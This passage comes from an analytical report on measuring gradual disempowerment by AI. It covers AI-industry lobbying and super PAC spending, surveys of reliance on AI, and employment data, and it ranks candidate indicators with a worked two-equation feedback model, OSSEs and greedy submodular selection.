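Lobbying reports also omit much of the AI industry's political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and dark money groups don't have to name their donors. The total is almost five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since the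 start of 2024. Campaign Legal Center advocates stricter rules, but others have also found that elections have become a major channel for the industry's money.

Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, usually monthly or quarterly. Close to an election, they must report large purchases within a day or two. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used these records to follow two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president and investors in the company, started in August 2025. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, started months later and supports tighter regulation. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Spending rose quickly, but the series covers only one election.

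The observation operator should keep the two networks' spending separate if the model is meant to estimate how far money weakens regulation. Of the $50.7 million, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. If one network spends $10 million against such a candidate and the other spends $10 million for him, the total is $20 million but the net push against regulation is zero.

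Spending also measures effort rather than influence. Bores lost his primary, but the networks' biggest bet of the general election also lost, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and so did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported. The same amount of spending can buy a lot of influence or almost none, and may even provoke voters.

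Lobbying can increase because the industry is losing. The Project On Government Oversight links the latest rise to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation, and it cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. In a model, spending should therefore depend on both the industry's wealth and the threat to it:

disclosed spending = *d* × (*p* × economic power + *q* × threat of regulation) + error

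Here *p* and *q* set how strongly each cause increases spending, and *d* is the share of spending that passes through disclosed channels. If economic power and the threat both grow, the total rises and a researcher can't tell which caused it. A count of serious bills, or a poll on support for regulation, would help separate the two causes.

Some influence involves no payment these records would capture. Issue One points out that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, the executive chairman of Oracle and a cofounder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all sit on the White House's AI advisory council. Federal lobbying reports also exclude most public relations work and anyone who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. A reasonable error for a fixed list of companies might be 30–40%, given the disagreement over the second quarter, but the error is unknown if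 the indicator is used to measure political influence.

### Reliance on AI for information

No agency publishes a regular statistic on how much people depend on AI to find things out. Pollsters ask about use instead, and the results vary widely with the question. In 2025, 34% of US adults told the Pew Research Center they had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. In an AP-NORC poll that July, about 60% said they used AI to search for information at least some of the time. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 7% of people across 48 markets used AI chatbots for news each week. These figures describe different populations and habits, so none of them is the correct measure of reliance.

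The Reuters Institute publishes its report once a year. Pew and AP-NORC ask about AI more often, but they change the questions as the technology changes, and results can take days to months to appear. Stanford's Adoption Monitor, which gathers surveys from several teams, shows that AI use has generally risen since the first surveys, although some recent ones show a decline in use at work. Comparable records rarely go back before 2023.

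In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a result of 34% has a typical random error of 1.5 points. The error in the change between two such surveys is 2.1 points, so a rise of 2 points could easily be chance. Real surveys have somewhat larger errors because pollsters have to weight their samples to match the population. Changing a question's wording can shift the result far more, as it did when the Census Bureau's figure for business use of AI jumped 8 points.

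The model variable here would be reliance, *u*, the share of people's information that comes through AI. The share of people who say they have *ever* used ChatGPT changes with *u* only while people are still trying it for the first time. Once nearly everyone has, that share stays near 100% even if people go from asking one question a month to fifty a day. In the precision formula, the indicator's sensitivity then falls to almost zero, and so does its value. A question about daily use would remain informative for longer. Both questions can miss AI use through search engines, which place AI answers above their links, so people may rely on AI heavily and truthfully say they don't use a chatbot.

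None of these questions measures whether people could manage without AI, which is what matters in a loop where relying on AI causes people to lose skills. Imagine two towns where 60% of adults use AI every day to look things up. People in both towns answer 8 of 10 factual questions correctly with AI, but without it they answer 7 in the first town and only 3 in the second. A survey of use would give the same result for both towns, although people in the second would struggle if the service failed, became expensive or began to mislead them.

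An agency could measure this directly by giving 500 randomly chosen people a question to research with AI and another 500 the same question without it. If about half of each group answered correctly, the difference between the groups would have a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. At $20 a person, the participants would cost $20,000, and recruitment and staff would cost more. A single test would measure how much AI helps. To find out whether people's own ability was declining, the agency would have to repeat the test with new questions of equal difficulty. It would also have to prevent people in the second group from using AI.

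### When publication changes behavior

Unlike the atmosphere, which is unaffected by published temperatures, companies and voters react to published statistics, so an indicator can become less accurate because people pay attention to it.

Political spending is the clearest case. Sledge found that the AI super PACs spent heavily in the primaries but cut back sharply for the general election as public anger over data centers and jobs grew. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. He compares them with a pro-Israel lobbying group that had moved its election spending "underground". According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of his article, Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules. This doesn't prove that publication caused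 the change, but a company that wants influence without attention has an obvious reason to spend through channels that nobody tracks.

Suppose the industry spends $100 million one year and discloses 80% of it, then spends $133 million the next year and discloses 60%. The published total is about $80 million in both years. If an assimilating model used a constant disclosed share, its estimate of spending would stay the same, even though spending had risen by a third.

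Publicity might instead make companies spend less, which would weaken the coupling that the indicator is supposed to measure. This may be good for society, but an estimate from before publication would no longer apply. An OSSE could test the effect of concealment by letting the disclosed share of spending fall as published spending rises in some nature runs, while the assimilating model assumes that the share stays constant. Indicators that still performed well would be safer to publish. Another option is to compare disclosures with something harder to hide, such as the amount of political advertising that people see.

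Targets can distort measures of AI use. Scheid quotes an economist at the jobs site Glassdoor who finds that employees worry about meeting their managers' targets for using AI. Employees with a target may open a chatbot for tasks that don't need it, and those who fear losing their jobs to AI may hide how much of their work it does. Labor share is harder to distort because no single company can move it much. Governments might respond to a low figure by raising wages or taxing profits, and the model should include that response because it would be a real correction, not a distortion of the measure.

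### New series and missing ones

The most detailed new source is Stanford's Canaries Dashboard, which tracks employment each month using records from the payroll company ADP. It follows 25,000 firms that stayed with ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the researchers could identify, more than 730 in all. The researchers rank the occupations by how much of their work AI could affect and compare the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth.

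Since November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed group, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22–25, it has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed group and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. Over almost three and a half years, that amounts to a fall of about 12% and a rise of about 7%. This age group made up only 7.4% of the sample. If its members were spread across occupations like everyone else, the decline would equal about 0.3% of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed in a national total. An indicator of a small, exposed group can show an effect years before labor share does.

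It isn't yet clear that AI caused the decline in junior hiring. The Lab's review includes one study that attributes the decline to remote work, and another in which some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. Researchers in Denmark found a similar pattern by age, but it didn't depend on whether a firm encouraged its workers to use AI. The original US researchers still found the pattern after allowing for remote work and interest rates. The sample leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed payroll provider, so it could miss jobs at new AI companies and job losses at firms that AI drove out of business.

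Adoption by firms is another candidate. Stanford's collection includes a survey of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, in which adoption was widespread and highest among US firms. Data on how people use AI may be more useful than adoption rates. The Lab found that young workers' employment was weaker in occupations where people tended to hand whole tasks to AI, but was not clearly related to the share of use in which people and AI worked together. The usage data come from Anthropic, which could change its definitions or stop publishing.

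AI's own share of output would be a more direct measure of economic power, but no statistical agency publishes it. Sales are a poor substitute. The Campaign Legal Center cites revenue of about $41 billion for the American AI market in 2025, which is about 0.1% of GDP. If a law firm pays $1,000 for AI that does $50,000 worth of legal work, national statistics count the work as the law firm's output. Measuring AI's share would require a rule for dividing that output between the lawyers and the AI. Here, a rule based on what the firm would have paid people to do the same work would give the AI a share 50 times larger than a rule based on the AI's price.

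AI's part in drafting law is also hard to count. In a model of government, this indicator could help show how many decisions officials delegate to AI. A legislature could require its staff to record when they use AI, but the record would be nearly useless if it didn't distinguish correcting a bill's grammar from choosing its penalties. Software that tries to detect AI-written text can't show who made the decisions either. Interviews about who proposed each important clause in a small sample of bills would probably be more informative than a count covering every bill.

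Researchers have also proposed an AI Power Disparity Index, which would combine several measures of how much power different groups have to shape AI. A single number is convenient for the public but makes feedbacks harder to estimate. If companies gained economic power while governments gained legal power over them, the two changes could cancel out in the index. The weights would also depend on assumptions about which kind of power matters most. An OSSE should test the components separately before anyone pays to maintain the index.

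### Bills and agency plans

In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many jobs they had cut, added or left unfilled because of AI. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The new series would be valuable because it would record the cause of job losses as well as their number, but employers would decide which cause to report. A company that wants to impress investors might attribute cuts to AI that it would have made anyway, while one that fears a boycott might describe cuts made because of AI as a reorganization. Researchers could check the reports against payroll records, for instance by testing whether the losses attributed to AI were concentrated in the occupations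 most exposed to it.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is less ambitious. It calls for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effects on jobs using data they already collect, so it doesn't fill the gaps in data on politics or culture. The Campaign Legal Center has called for stronger disclosure of election spending, which would fill one of those gaps, but this is still a recommendation.

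### The candidates compared

The costs in the table are what a new monitoring group would pay, not what governments and companies already spend to produce the data.

| Indicator | Coupling it could inform | Frequency | Delay | Error | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | AI's effect on the division of income | Quarterly | 5 weeks | About 0.7 points, including price shocks | Free |
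| Lobbying disclosures | Economic power to political influence | Quarterly | 3 weeks | 30–40% for a fixed list of firms; unknown for influence | Free, plus work to classify firms |
| Election spending | Economic power to political influence, and any backlash | Monthly or quarterly, faster near elections | Days to months | Unknown, because some donors are hidden | Free, plus work to trace donors |
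| Surveys of AI use | AI capability to reliance | Yearly or irregular | Days to months | 1.5 points from sampling; wording can add 8 or more | Free if published; unknown for new questions |
| Tests of ability without AI | Reliance to loss of skills | Not yet collected | Unknown | About 3 points for 1,000 people | $20,000 for participants, plus staff |
| Stanford payroll data | AI capability to demand for workers | Monthly | About 2 months | Unknown; the sample isn't representative | Free for published results |
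| AI adoption by firms | AI capability to demand for workers | Every two weeks in the Census survey | Under a month | Wording changed the result by 8 points | Free |
| Company reports of AI job losses | AI capability to demand for workers | Quarterly, if the bill passes | Unknown | Unknown; employers choose the cause | Unknown |
| AI's share of output | AI capability to economic power | Not yet collected | Unknown | Unknown; the rule for dividing output could change it 50-fold | Unknown |
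| AI's part in drafting law | Reliance to officials' loss of skills | Not yet collected | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Power Disparity Index | Several at once, which it can't separate | Proposed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

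## How does the ranking come out in a small worked case?

A model with two equations is small enough to score by hand. In its single loop, a falling labor share gives the AI industry more political influence, which pushes labor share down further. All the numbers are invented, so the rankings illustrate the method and aren't advice about which real indicators to collect.

### The two equations

Let *E* be the number of percentage points by which labor share has fallen, and let *K* be an index of the AI industry's influence. Both start at 0. Each year,

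new *E* = *E* + 1 + *βK*

new *K* = *K* + *αE*

where the right-hand sides use the previous year's values. The 1 is the direct effect of automation, which lowers labor share by one point a year. The coupling strength *α* (alpha) is the influence the industry gains each year for every point that labor share has fallen. The other coupling strength, *β* (beta), is the number of points that labor share loses each year for every unit of influence. The loop gain is their product, *αβ*.

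Applying the equations five times gives:

| Year | *E* | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | *α* |
| 3 | 3 + *αβ* | 3*α* |
| 4 | 4 + 4*αβ* | 6*α* + *α*²*β* |
| 5 | 5 + 10*αβ* + (*αβ*)² | 10*α* + 5*α*²*β* |

Suppose the true values are *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.3. After five years, labor share has fallen by 5.60 points and the influence index is 2.06. Without the feedback loop, labor share would have fallen by 5 points, so the loop has added only 0.6 points.

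In this model, any positive loop gain, even one below 1, eventually makes both quantities grow exponentially, because both accumulate and nothing opposes them. The yearly growth rate is √(*αβ*), or about 24% here, so a higher gain makes the trouble serious sooner.

### Two societies with the same labor share

In every row of the table, *E* depends on *α* and *β* only through their product. A second society with *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1 has the same loop gain, 0.06, and its labor share falls by the same amount every year, so even a century of perfect labor-share data couldn't distinguish the two societies. In statistical terms, the data identify the loop gain but not the separate coupling strengths.

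This is because nobody has measured *K*. If a second society had every value of *K* tripled, *α* tripled and *β* divided by three, its labor share would follow the same path as the first society's, but its influence index after five years would be 6.18 instead of 2.06. Only measuring *K* itself can distinguish the two.

The difference matters to a government that wants to weaken the loop. Suppose it could pass either a campaign-finance law that lowers *α* by 0.1 or a labor law that lowers *β* by 0.1. In the first society, the campaign-finance law would halve the loop gain and the labor law would cut it by a third. In the second, the campaign-finance law would cut the loop gain by a sixth and the labor law would end the loop.

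### Scoring the indicators

Both coupling strengths are positive, and our estimates of them could plausibly be off by a multiplicative factor, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms (ln). We give ln *α* and ln *β* independent bell-shaped priors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, so *α* is probably between 0.12 and 0.33 and *β* between 0.18 and 0.49. Since ln *αβ* is the sum of the two logarithms, its standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, which corresponds to roughly a factor of two either way in *αβ*.

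Each indicator gives one reading in year five, with an error of 0.5. We treat lobbying disclosures as a direct reading of *K*. This is generous, because spending measures effort better than influence.

The formula for posterior precision then gives the score of each indicator. For labor share, the calculation runs as follows:

1. **Sensitivity.** A small change in ln *α* changes *E* by 10*αβ* + 2(*αβ*)² = 0.607 times as much. The sensitivity to ln *β* is the same.
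2. **Added precision.** The squared sensitivity divided by the error variance is 0.607² / 0.5² = 1.47.
3. **Posterior precision.** Each prior precision is 1/0.5² = 4. The posterior precision matrix therefore has 4 + 1.47 = 5.47 in both diagonal positions and 1.47 in the other two.
4. **Posterior variances.** The determinant is 5.47² − 1.47² = 27.8. Inverting the matrix gives each logarithm a variance of 5.47/27.8 = 0.197, or a standard deviation of 0.44. Their covariance is −1.47/27.8 = −0.053. It is negative because, for a given fall in labor share, a higher *α* requires a lower *β*.
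5. **Loop gain.** The variance of ln *αβ* is 0.197 + 0.197 − 2 × 0.053 = 0.288, a standard deviation of 0.54.
6. **Expected information gain.** The prior precision matrix has determinant 4 × 4 = 16, so the gain is ½ ln(27.8/16) = 0.28. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

The other rows use the same steps. For lobbying, the sensitivities are 2.12 to ln *α* and only 0.06 to ln *β*.

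| Readings | Uncertainty in ln *α* | Uncertainty in ln *β* | Uncertainty in ln *αβ* | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Labor share | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Lobbying | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Two independent labor-share measures | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Two independent lobbying measures | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.15 |
| Labor share and lobbying | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 1.03 |

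Lobbying provides three times as much information as labor share, but the two are almost equally good for estimating the loop gain, because nearly all the information from lobbying concerns *α* and the uncertainty about *β* remains.

Two labor-share measures do as well on the loop gain as labor share and lobbying together, so an agency that only wants to know how fast the loop is running could choose either pair. An agency that has to decide which link to weaken should choose labor share and lobbying, because that pair reduces the uncertainty about the ratio of *α* to *β* from 0.71 to 0.51, while two labor-share measures leave it unchanged.

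Information gain alone would have led to a third choice, two lobbying measures. That pair scores lowest on the loop gain because the second measure mostly refines an estimate of *α* that was already good. An agency that can't settle on one target could instead look for the set whose worst score across several targets is as good as possible. *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008) studies this problem.

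The errors in the example are somewhat optimistic. An error of 0.5 is about 24% of the expected influence index, while two counts of the same companies' lobbying differed by 38%. If both errors were 0.7, the uncertainty about the loop gain would be 0.60 after measuring labor share and 0.56 after measuring lobbying.

The result for the pair of labor-share measures is even more optimistic, because it assumes that their errors are independent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Commerce Department both publish a labor share, but a burst of inflation would affect both figures. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, adding the second measure would reduce the uncertainty about the loop gain from 0.54 to only 0.52, rather than to 0.45.

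### An indicator that is useless alone

Now suppose that the industry also gains influence because people rely on AI for information. This adds an unknown amount to *K* by year five, with a standard deviation of 1.5. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore the further effect of this extra influence on labor share. (Including it would make labor share harder to interpret as well.)

A high lobbying reading could now come from a high *α* or from heavy reliance on AI. The effective error variance rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + 1.5² = 2.5. Measuring lobbying alone now leaves the uncertainty about ln *α* at 0.42 instead of 0.21, and the information gain falls from 0.85 nats to 0.19.

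If the agency could also measure the effect of reliance exactly, it could subtract that effect from the lobbying reading and get back to 0.21. Reliance data alone would provide no information about *α* or *β*, because neither affects reliance in this model. Similarly, if you weigh a cat by holding it on a bathroom scale, you need to know your own weight so you can subtract it.

No survey would measure the effect exactly, but one that reduced the uncertainty about it from 1.5 to 0.5 would bring the uncertainty about ln *α* down to 0.28, achieving most of the possible reduction.

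Two readings are complementary when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an extreme case in which someone tosses two fair coins and wants to know whether they landed differently. Seeing only one coin leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, but seeing both gives the answer.

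Anyone who ranks indicators one at a time will put such a reading last. An agency that scored reliance on AI by itself in this model would drop it, and its lobbying data would then be hard to interpret.

### Choosing a set of indicators

The 11 candidate indicators compared earlier can form 2,047 different sets, and a computer could score all of them in this model almost instantly. But there are almost 850 million ways to choose 10 indicators from 40, and each score could take hours if it came from a large simulation.

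The usual shortcut is greedy selection. Researchers choose the best single indicator, then the one that adds most to it, and continue until the budget runs out. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, used this method to decide where to put temperature sensors in an office. They proved that finding the best set of locations is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In a test small enough to solve exactly, with up to five sensors in 16 possible places, greedy selection always came within 5% of the best score.

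The greedy set is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of the same size if the score meets three conditions. It must be zero when no indicators are selected, never fall when an indicator is added, and be submodular. A submodular score has diminishing returns, so adding an indicator to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one.

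Suppose the best set has *k* indicators, and call the difference between its score and that of the greedy set so far the gap. Adding all *k* indicators to the greedy set would close the gap. With diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least their joint contribution, so at least one of them closes at least 1/*k* of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well as that one. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best score, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

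The argument requires one indicator to close its share of the gap, and this step fails when indicators are complementary. Suppose the agency can collect two of four candidates: two labor-share measures, a lobbying measure, and an exact measure of reliance.

| Readings, with reliance unknown unless measured | Information gain (nats) | Uncertainty in ln *αβ* |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 0.28 | 0.54 |
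| Lobbying | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Reliance | 0 | 0.71 |
| Two labor-share measures | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Labor share and lobbying | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Labor share and reliance | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Lobbying and reliance | 0.85 | 0.53 |

If the score is information gain, greedy selection picks labor share and then the second labor-share measure, for a total of 0.45. The best pair is lobbying and reliance, which scores 0.85, so the greedy pair achieves 53% of the best score. The proof that greedy selection of two indicators achieves at least 75% requires one member of the best pair to score at least half of 0.85 by itself, but lobbying scores 0.19 and reliance scores 0.

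Krause and Guestrin show that information gain has diminishing returns if the readings are independent once the target quantities are known. That condition fails here, because someone who knew *α* and *β* exactly could still use a reading of reliance to predict the lobbying figure. The agency could restore the condition by making reliance one of the target quantities, but the score would then count learning about reliance even when it didn't help estimate *α* or *β*.

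Krause and colleagues also describe a way to check a greedy result without knowing the best set. The check adds the largest remaining gains to the greedy score, one for each indicator the budget allows. If returns diminish, no set of that size can score higher than this total. In the example, lobbying would add 0.13 to the greedy pair and reliance would add nothing, so the check gives an upper limit of 0.59. The best pair actually scores 0.85, but you couldn't tell from the calculation that the limit is wrong.

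A weaker guarantee survives. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure how far a score departs from diminishing returns with the submodularity ratio:

*γ* = sum of the separate gains from adding each indicator ÷ gain from adding them all together

The ratio *γ* is the lowest value over the relevant starting sets and additions. For any score that never falls when data are added, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−*γ*) of the best score, which Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk (2020) show in a more general form in *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions*. Here *γ* is 0.19, so greedy selection is guaranteed only about 17% of the best score. It did much better than that in this example. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017) report in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* that it often performs well in practice on scores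 without diminishing returns.

Whether greedy selection finds the best pair also depends on the target, even with the same data. If the agency cares only about the loop gain, the best pair is two labor-share measures, and greedy selection finds it. If the agency cares only about *α*, greedy selection chooses lobbying first, because lobbying leaves an uncertainty of 0.42 against 0.44 for labor share. It then adds reliance, which completes the best pair. Greedy selection misses the best pair only when the score combines everything, because labor share then scores slightly better and is chosen first.

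Choosing the indicators with the highest individual scores is riskier than greedy selection. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, call this the oblivious algorithm because it ignores overlap between the choices, and they prove a weaker guarantee for it than for greedy selection. In the original example, without the unknown effect of reliance, it would choose two lobbying measures.

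Working backward is better here. Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk consider this approach, which starts with every candidate and discards those whose loss matters least. All four candidates together score 1.16 nats. Dropping one labor-share measure lowers the score by 0.13, while dropping reliance lowers it by 0.57 and dropping lobbying lowers it even more. Dropping the other labor-share measure next leaves lobbying and reliance, the best pair. Working backward isn't always right either, but it starts with the complementary indicators together, so it accounts for what each contributes. For a dozen indicators and a fast model, scoring every set is safer than either shortcut.

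### Information per dollar

When indicators have different prices, choosing the one that adds the most information per dollar can go badly wrong on a fixed budget. Suppose an agency has $95,000 and two candidates. The first costs $10,000 and provides 0.10 nats, and the second costs $90,000 and provides 0.80. The first provides slightly more per dollar, so the agency buys it. The remaining $85,000 is too little for the second, so the agency ends up with 0.10 nats when it could have had 0.80.

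Krause and colleagues avoid this by trying every possible starting set of up to three indicators and applying the rule to the rest of the budget each time. This restores the 63% guarantee for scores with diminishing returns, though it takes much more computing.

Free data can change how much a paid indicator is worth. Suppose that in the example both labor-share measures and lobbying are free, and only the reliance survey costs money. The agency should collect the three free series first, which together provide 0.59 nats. Adding the reliance survey then provides another 0.57 nats, more than any single indicator provided at the start, even though the survey looked worthless on its own.

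A similar difficulty arises when indicators are valued by their effect on a decision. Krause and Guestrin's *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that this value doesn't have diminishing returns, because someone may need several observations before changing course. If a legislature would act only when two separate indicators both pointed to a strong loop, neither indicator would be useful alone, and a budget office that required proof of each one's value in isolation would reject both.

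### Readings that come too late

The choice of year five for the readings in the example was arbitrary. The table gives the result of taking a single reading in a different year, with the same error of 0.5 and without the unknown effect of reliance.

| Year of reading | Fall in labor share so far | Uncertainty in ln *αβ* from labor share | Uncertainty in ln *αβ* from lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.06 points | 0.70 | 0.66 |
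| 4 | 4.24 points | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 5.60 points | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 7.22 points | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 9.18 points | 0.21 | 0.47 |

By year three the loop has lowered labor share by only 0.06 of a point, far too little to detect with an error of 0.5. Lobbying is then the better indicator, because influence responds to *α* a year before any feedback reaches labor share. By year seven labor share is the better indicator, because the feedback has had time to build up in it, while a lobbying reading still gives little information about *β*.

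Waiting until year seven for one labor-share reading would give a better estimate of the loop gain than any pair of indicators in year five, but labor share would fall another 3.6 points in the meantime. If the government has to decide in year five, the later reading can't inform that decision. An agency should therefore set the decision date before it ranks the indicators, and score each one using only the data that will have been published by then.

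Economists have found the same kind of reversal in real data. *A look into the factor model black box* (Bańbura and Rünstler, 2006) used 76 monthly series to forecast growth in euro area gross domestic product (GDP). Figures on real activity, such as industrial production, measure parts of GDP directly, but the most important ones came out six to eight weeks after the month ended. Surveys of businesses and consumers were available as soon as the month ended.

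They removed one group of series at a time and calculated how much this increased the uncertainty in the model's estimate of the current state of the economy. In the second month of the quarter being forecast, removing the surveys raised the uncertainty by 43%, while removing the real-activity data raised it by only 1%. When they repeated the calculation as if every series had been published immediately, removing the surveys made no difference, and removing the real-activity data raised the uncertainty by 27%.

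The effect on the forecasts was much smaller. With the real publication dates, leaving out the surveys raised the typical error for the same month only from 0.28 to 0.29, because most of the error came from sources that none of the data could reduce. Even so, an analyst who ignored publication dates would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

Delay causes losses even when a measurement still arrives in time to be useful. In the climate example, Cooke and colleagues estimated that each year of delay in launching a better observing system would lose about $250 billion, around 30 times the cost of tripling the world's spending on climate observations. No comparable figure exists for AI's effects on society, but the climate result shows that a planner can easily spend too long perfecting the list of indicators.

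### The case for collecting everything cheap

If an indicator costs almost nothing, ranking it may be more trouble than collecting it. Decision theory supports collecting it anyway, up to a point. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. The philosopher Janina Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931. The intuition is that new evidence either leaves the best action unchanged, so nothing is lost, or reveals a better one.

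Complementarity strengthens the argument, because nobody can be sure today which apparently useless series will later explain a puzzling one. The argument applies most to data that can't be recovered later, such as survey answers. If two indicators are equally cheap, collection should usually start with the one that would otherwise be lost, even if the other scores higher now.

Good's result assumes that collecting the evidence is free and doesn't change what is being studied. Publishing statistics about political spending may violate the second condition, since companies can respond by moving money into undisclosed channels. An agency could collect the data and delay publication, but this would somewhat reduce public accountability.

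A large collection of indicators is also easy to misuse. Suppose an agency tracks 20 indicators separately and sounds an alarm whenever one moves by an amount that chance would produce 5% of the time. If the indicators are independent and nothing has really changed, there is a 64% chance of at least one alarm. The agency can avoid this by putting all the readings into one model, as data assimilation does, or by setting a stricter threshold for each indicator.

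So a ranking is most useful for expensive indicators, such as repeated tests of what people can do without AI. It makes sense to start collecting public records and answers to a few stable survey questions now, and to rank those indicators later.

### Replacing the shortcut with a full OSSE

All these scores rely on linearization, which treats the sensitivities as constant near *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.3. The prior is wide enough for this to matter. Repeating the calculation for year five with both coupling strengths about 30% lower or 42% higher gives a different order:

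| True coupling strengths | Uncertainty in ln *αβ* from labor share | Uncertainty in ln *αβ* from lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| *α* = 0.14, *β* = 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| *α* = 0.20, *β* = 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| *α* = 0.28, *β* = 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Lobbying is better if the loop is weak, and labor share is clearly better if it is strong. The near tie in the middle row is a coincidence of the values chosen. Since the agency doesn't know the true values of *α* and *β*, it needs to average the results of many full OSSEs, each with values drawn from the prior. These OSSEs can also include random yearly shocks to *E* and *K*, and a bias and a publication delay for each indicator, all of which the hand calculation left out.

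For each set of indicators, researchers would record how much the uncertainty about the loop gain fell, how far the estimate was from the truth, and whether it arrived before the decision. The distance from the truth shows when a biased indicator has produced a confident but wrong estimate. Researchers can also record the year each set would have led a government to act, as Cooke and colleagues did for their two satellite systems.

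In the first trial, the assimilating model can use the same two equations as the nature run. With no shocks or biases and a much narrower prior, such as 0.05 instead of 0.5, the average results should match the hand calculation almost exactly. If they don't, the code has a mistake, and it is better to find it before making the trial more realistic, for example by using a nature run that works differently from the assimilating model.

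## Can the ranking be trusted when the model of society may be wrong?

NASA's rule for weather OSSEs is to run one only if researchers can model the phenomenon, simulate the new observations and assimilate them. The rule is also a good test for societal OSSEs. Privé (2023) presented it to the US National Academies in *OSSEs*. Privé (2015) had warned in *Observing System Simulation Experiments for Fun and Profit* that an OSSE can't tell you what will necessarily happen in the real world.

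For gradual disempowerment, the hardest condition to meet is having a model of the phenomenon. Economists have reasonable models of how automation changes labor's share of income, but nobody has a tested model of how an AI company's wealth becomes political influence. Weather researchers find out every day how wrong their model is, but a model of society might run for years before anyone could tell how wrong it was.

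Researchers can simulate observations of only some indicators. They can do so for labor share and for random surveys because they know roughly how large the errors are. They can simulate lobbying disclosures as a record of declared spending, but not as a measure of influence, because nobody knows how large the error in that measure is. They can't simulate observations of AI's share of output until someone settles how to divide output between people and AI.

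Assimilating an indicator into a small model takes little computing, but the model needs a variable that the indicator measures. A survey of reliance on AI would score zero in a model that doesn't represent culture, much as cloud-affected satellite readings looked worthless in a forecasting system that couldn't use them.

Under a strict reading, the rule allows an OSSE of a few well-understood links but not of the whole thesis. That makes sense for an agency about to spend $500 million on a satellite. An agency choosing between cheap surveys can accept a worse model, as long as it knows which results depend on the model being right.

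### A loop that isn't there

The two-equation model from the worked case shows how far a wrong assumption can mislead. In it, *α* sets how fast a falling labor share adds to the AI industry's influence, and *β* sets how fast that influence lowers labor share. Automation also lowers labor share directly (the "push"), by exactly one point a year.

Now suppose the true society has no loop. Influence has no effect on labor share, so *β* and the loop gain are both zero. Automation is speeding up instead, and the push grows by 0.1 points a year, from 1.0 points in the first year to 1.4 in the fifth. After five years labor share has fallen by 6.0 points.

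An analyst who assumes a constant push of 1 expects a fall of 5 + 10*αβ* + (*αβ*)² points. Setting this equal to 6.0 gives a loop gain of 0.099, higher than the 0.06 in the original example, where the loop was real. Without the prior, a labor-share reading with an error of 0.5 points gives 0.099 ± 0.049. If the error were 0.1 points, the uncertainty would shrink to ± 0.010, and the analyst would be almost certain of a loop that doesn't exist. The worked case's prior doesn't prevent this, because it is bell-shaped in the logarithms of *α* and *β* and so rules out a gain of exactly zero.

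The error grows when the analyst forecasts future years. With a gain of 0.099, the model forecasts a fall of 24.5 points by year ten. If the push keeps growing by 0.1 a year, the actual fall is 14.5 points.

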